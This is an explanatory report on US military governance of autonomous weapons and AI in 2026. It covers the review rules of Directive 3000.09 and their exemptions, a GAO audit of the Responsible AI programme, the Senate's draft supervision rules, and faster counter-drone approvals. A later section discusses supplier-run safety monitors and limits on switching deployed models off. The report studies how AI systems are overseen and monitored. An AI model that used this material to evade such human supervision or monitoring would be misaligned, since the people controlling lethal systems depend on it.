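Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures.

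The exemptions are broad. The table applies them to weapons from earlier examples, and the classifications are the author's reading of the text.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade's drone with approval mode only | No | The operator selects each target, so the drone is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an optional veto mode | Yes | In veto mode it selects targets itself, and it is not defending a base or vehicle |
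| Phalanx on a crewed ship | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends the ship against objects |
| The airbase turret that fires at people by itself | Yes | The exemption for local defence covers only objects |
| A jammer that chooses which drones to disrupt | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| A mine such as CAPTOR | No | The directive does not apply to mines |
| Targeting software such as Maven | Probably not | The directive covers weapon systems, and Maven is not itself a weapon |

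The exemption for local defence is understandable, because a base under attack by drones needs help soon and navies have used automatic defensive guns since 1980. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. But a defensive purpose does not reliably mean low risk when friendly aircraft are nearby. The exemption probably covers Patriot batteries that defend a base in automatic mode, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

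The Maven row matters too. The most closely examined AI-assisted mistake of 2026 involved software to which these rules probably don't apply at all.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the rules on human judgment, area and time limits, or testing.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment, criticise any approach that relies on a yes-or-no label. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they argue that lawmakers need to ask how autonomous a weapon is. The table partly supports them, since adding one mode to the brigade's drone raises the number of senior reviews from zero to two.

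### Did the January 2026 memo drop the human-judgment rule?

On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argues that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment.

The published text does not support that reading, because it mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, and a memo does not cancel a directive by leaving it out. In June, NDTV still described the requirement as current policy. The memo has a classified annex, so nobody outside the government can rule out a change there, but there is no public evidence of one.

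The memo's actual provisions give Human Rights Watch better grounds for concern. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is department policy rather than statute, so the board could arguably waive parts of it, including parts that the directive's own waiver provision does not cover. Hegseth also told the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo.

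In another order, Hegseth calls for the latest commercial AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which would make the testing rules harder to follow. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 mock attacks, so testers would have to run ten a day for every new model. The order probably concerns general-purpose models more than a drone's target recogniser, but Maven uses a general-purpose model to rank targets. A monitor that checks only measured limits would avoid this monthly retesting.

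The directive's 2023 requirements may no longer be current as of December 2026. In June, the US president allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text.

### A doctrine that allows for full autonomy

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the January memo. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, a new chapter on the future of targeting warns that fast warfare and enemy progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

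That sentence describes a possible future and does not authorise anything. According to the same document, relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. Under the doctrine, forces should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The revision also added material on reducing civilian harm.

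A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with Phalanx and with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official did not count those systems' software as AI. The statement also does not specify which decisions are critical.

Some targeting experts hope more automation would catch errors like the one at Minab. Software could, for instance, compare each target record with public sites such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Satellite images had shown a play area at the school for years, so this check might well have flagged the school. The check would be a useful layer because the public map and the target database are separate sources.

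### The audit of ten AI projects

The most detailed public evidence on whether actual projects apply these rules comes from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out the programme's six tenets, which cover areas such as oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies.

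The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy.

| Subject | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks identified in operational use | Six had identified risks, four had not |
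| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four said theirs were not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | Ten |
| Oversight bodies established or begun in guidance | Nine |
| Steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | Seven |

The six projects with identified risks attracted attention, but a safety analysis is meant to find risks. The four that reported none may be low-risk office tools, or their teams may not have looked hard enough.

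More worryingly, EconoTimes reports that in those four cases none of the project's requirements matched the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some projects were at an early stage, and that the tenets come from a memo the department expects people to follow rather than from a binding instruction.

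"Monitoring" in this survey means watching an AI's outputs after it enters service, unlike a safety monitor, which blocks an attack. The three uncertain answers are still directly relevant to unintended engagements, because if nobody collects a recogniser's mistakes in the field, its developers won't know whether its error rate has risen since the tests.

GAO's survey covered ten projects, fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that officials had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO did not choose the ten at random, and the answers came from the projects' own officials. The results show that these gaps exist in some Pentagon projects, but they can't be used to estimate how common the gaps are across the department.

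### Three people for ten posts

The office that should help these projects is small. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten positions for Responsible AI, and by February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, which had already moved the chief digital and AI officer down a level. The officer used to report to the deputy secretary of defense and now reports to the head of research and engineering, who also chairs the effort to remove barriers.

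Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. A council where the services could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organised it were busy with other work. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration would have eased problems they had during that time. The council has since resumed but has no charter setting its duties or meeting schedule.

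Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, reports a Marine Corps complaint that the tools for checking AI were not available on classified systems. Engineers can't use those tools to verify a target recogniser that runs on a classified network. The Air Force responded that suppliers' models come with too little information about their data and algorithms.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a charter for the council and address the vacant posts. It also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on who is responsible for AI and its workforce. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

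The vacancies matter mainly because the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's Responsible AI plan, and nearly half the work under that plan was unfinished. The audit doesn't measure mistaken attacks, and a fully staffed office might hold meetings and publish guides without preventing any.

### The Senate's attempt to write the rules into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out more of what a weapon needs:

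- Human operators can supervise it.
- They have a way to intervene or end an attack.
- A fail-safe lets them take manual control.
- They receive enough data to monitor what it is doing.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also make the senior review a statutory requirement. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that do not come from a statute, so it could no longer waive the review. The committee still wants the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would forbid them outright only for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

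An incident repository is the most valuable provision for learning whether layered oversight works. It would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, including some of the prevented attacks that accident investigations leave out. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of all engagements, and crews would have to report their own near misses, which they are unlikely to do if a report can end a career.

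Manual control is harder to apply than the draft suggests. Nobody can take over a drone whose link has failed, and no gunner can replace Phalanx in the last seconds before a missile hits. A drone that breaks off by itself may satisfy the provision, depending on how lawyers read "fail-safe".

Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The directive already requires the office to set standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after fielding. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, so the office would probably have to choose which weapons to examine closely.

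One section of the same bill could also weaken independent testing. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that exists to field autonomous weapons quickly has a reason to pass them, as their developers do, whereas the test office judges them from outside.

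In October, only the Senate's version of the bill included the section on the new command. By early December, support for including the command in the final bill looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. It was unclear whether the rules on supervision, records and incidents would survive. They will apply only if the final bill includes them and becomes law.

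### Fewer repeated reviews for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. A military service may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must also give temporary or conditional approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk.

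Much of this is sensible. If the Navy's safety board has already reviewed a gun for guarding a pier, the Army learns little by repeating the review for the same gun on the same kind of pier. Duplicate reviews also take up the time of experts who could be examining something new.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a material change. A gun at a remote desert base and the same gun ten kilometres from an airport have identical hardware and software, but only the second is likely to encounter an airliner. Depending on how "same use case" is interpreted, the two deployments could count as the same or different. A software update that retrains the recogniser raises a similar question.

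These reviews also matter more than they do for other weapons, because a supervised gun that defends a base against drones is usually exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The safety and legal reviews are therefore among the few outside checks before the gun enters service.

The memo's incentives favour approval. An official who refuses a request must give written reasons to a joint task force. An official who does not answer within 30 days can expect the requester to notify the defense secretary's office. The published summaries describe no duty to explain an approval. However, the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, leaves the rules on when troops may use these weapons unchanged. It also states that the memo does not authorise anyone to compromise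 public safety.

### The case for speed and the reply

Hegseth argued in the January memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its makers intended. In September General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American units must expect autonomous systems to hunt them while the enemy jams their communications (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Forces that wait for a link to an operator would then be at a disadvantage.

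Critics answer that testing is part of what makes a weapon useful. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because troops need to know when a system is likely to fail. Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September that recent events suggested the government was putting adoption ahead of governance. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, also raised concerns, saying in 2025 that the Pentagon has enough principles but is often unclear about who is responsible for what.

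Both sides describe real risks, as the losses in Kuwait in March 2026 show. Better defences might have saved the six American soldiers killed in the drone attack, and more careful identification might have kept Kuwaiti forces from then shooting down three fighter jets.

Whether more testing saves lives overall depends on where the weapon will be used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month at a base under frequent attack. It has a 10% chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, and three more months of testing would lower that chance to 2%. The tests would save 0.8 lives on average, but the delay would lead to six deaths. At a quiet base, where the gun would save one soldier every two years, the same delay would lead to about 0.13 deaths on average, and the tests would be well worth doing.

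Given these numbers, temporary approval for the first base and full testing for the second would be better than a single rule for both. Hegseth's counter-drone memo allows something like this. But the memo also covers bases in the United States, where attacks are rare and airliners are common, so the strongest argument for speed does not apply there. His general claim that slowness is the greater risk comes with no published estimate of either risk.

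### Safeguards run by an AI supplier

An AI company can also provide a layer of oversight. It can prohibit some uses in its contract, train its model to refuse certain requests, or run separate software on its own servers to block those requests. This software is a kind of safety monitor that the company, rather than the armed forces, operates.

This arrangement led to a dispute in February 2026. Anthropic, whose Claude model is part of Maven, declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the technology not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the designation in court.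 In October it asked a federal appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny.

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon soon after the designation. Human Rights Watch describes the deal as allowing "any lawful use", the wording that Hegseth's January memo requires in all the department's AI contracts. Lawful use is a looser limit than Directive 3000.09. The directive is policy, not law, so an attack can comply with the law of war even if nobody tested the weapon as the directive requires.

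A contract of this kind removes a written prohibition but not necessarily the technical safeguards, which face separate pressure. The January memo calls for models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the presidential memo of June bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault could presumably still warn the Pentagon, but could not switch the model off on its own.

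There is a good argument for that restriction. A commander cannot base plans on a system that a company may turn off during a battle, and a single decision or server failure at the company could affect every unit at once. Many people would also prefer elected governments to decide how armed forces fight. The argument against it is that the supplier often knows most about how its model fails, and the Air Force's complaint about opaque models suggests that the customer can't always find those failures itself. Requiring suppliers to disclose test results and known weaknesses, and letting the armed forces run the monitor, would partly address both concerns.

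Supplier safeguards would still miss many of the errors that lead to unintended engagements. Software on a company's servers cannot supervise a drone that has lost its communications link. It can also recognise a forbidden kind of request more easily than a false fact in a permitted one. If a planner at Central Command had asked for a ranking of Iranian naval facilities, the request would have looked the same whether or not one of the listed facilities was actually a school.

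### International positions

International commitments are less specific than the American rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch urged governments at talks in Geneva in March 2026 to support a draft treaty that would ban some and regulate others. In September, 128 countries agreed on a common description of the weapons under negotiation, but it does not restrict any of them. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if the agreement were written down, the word "involved" would not specify how close to the attack a person's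 decision has to come.
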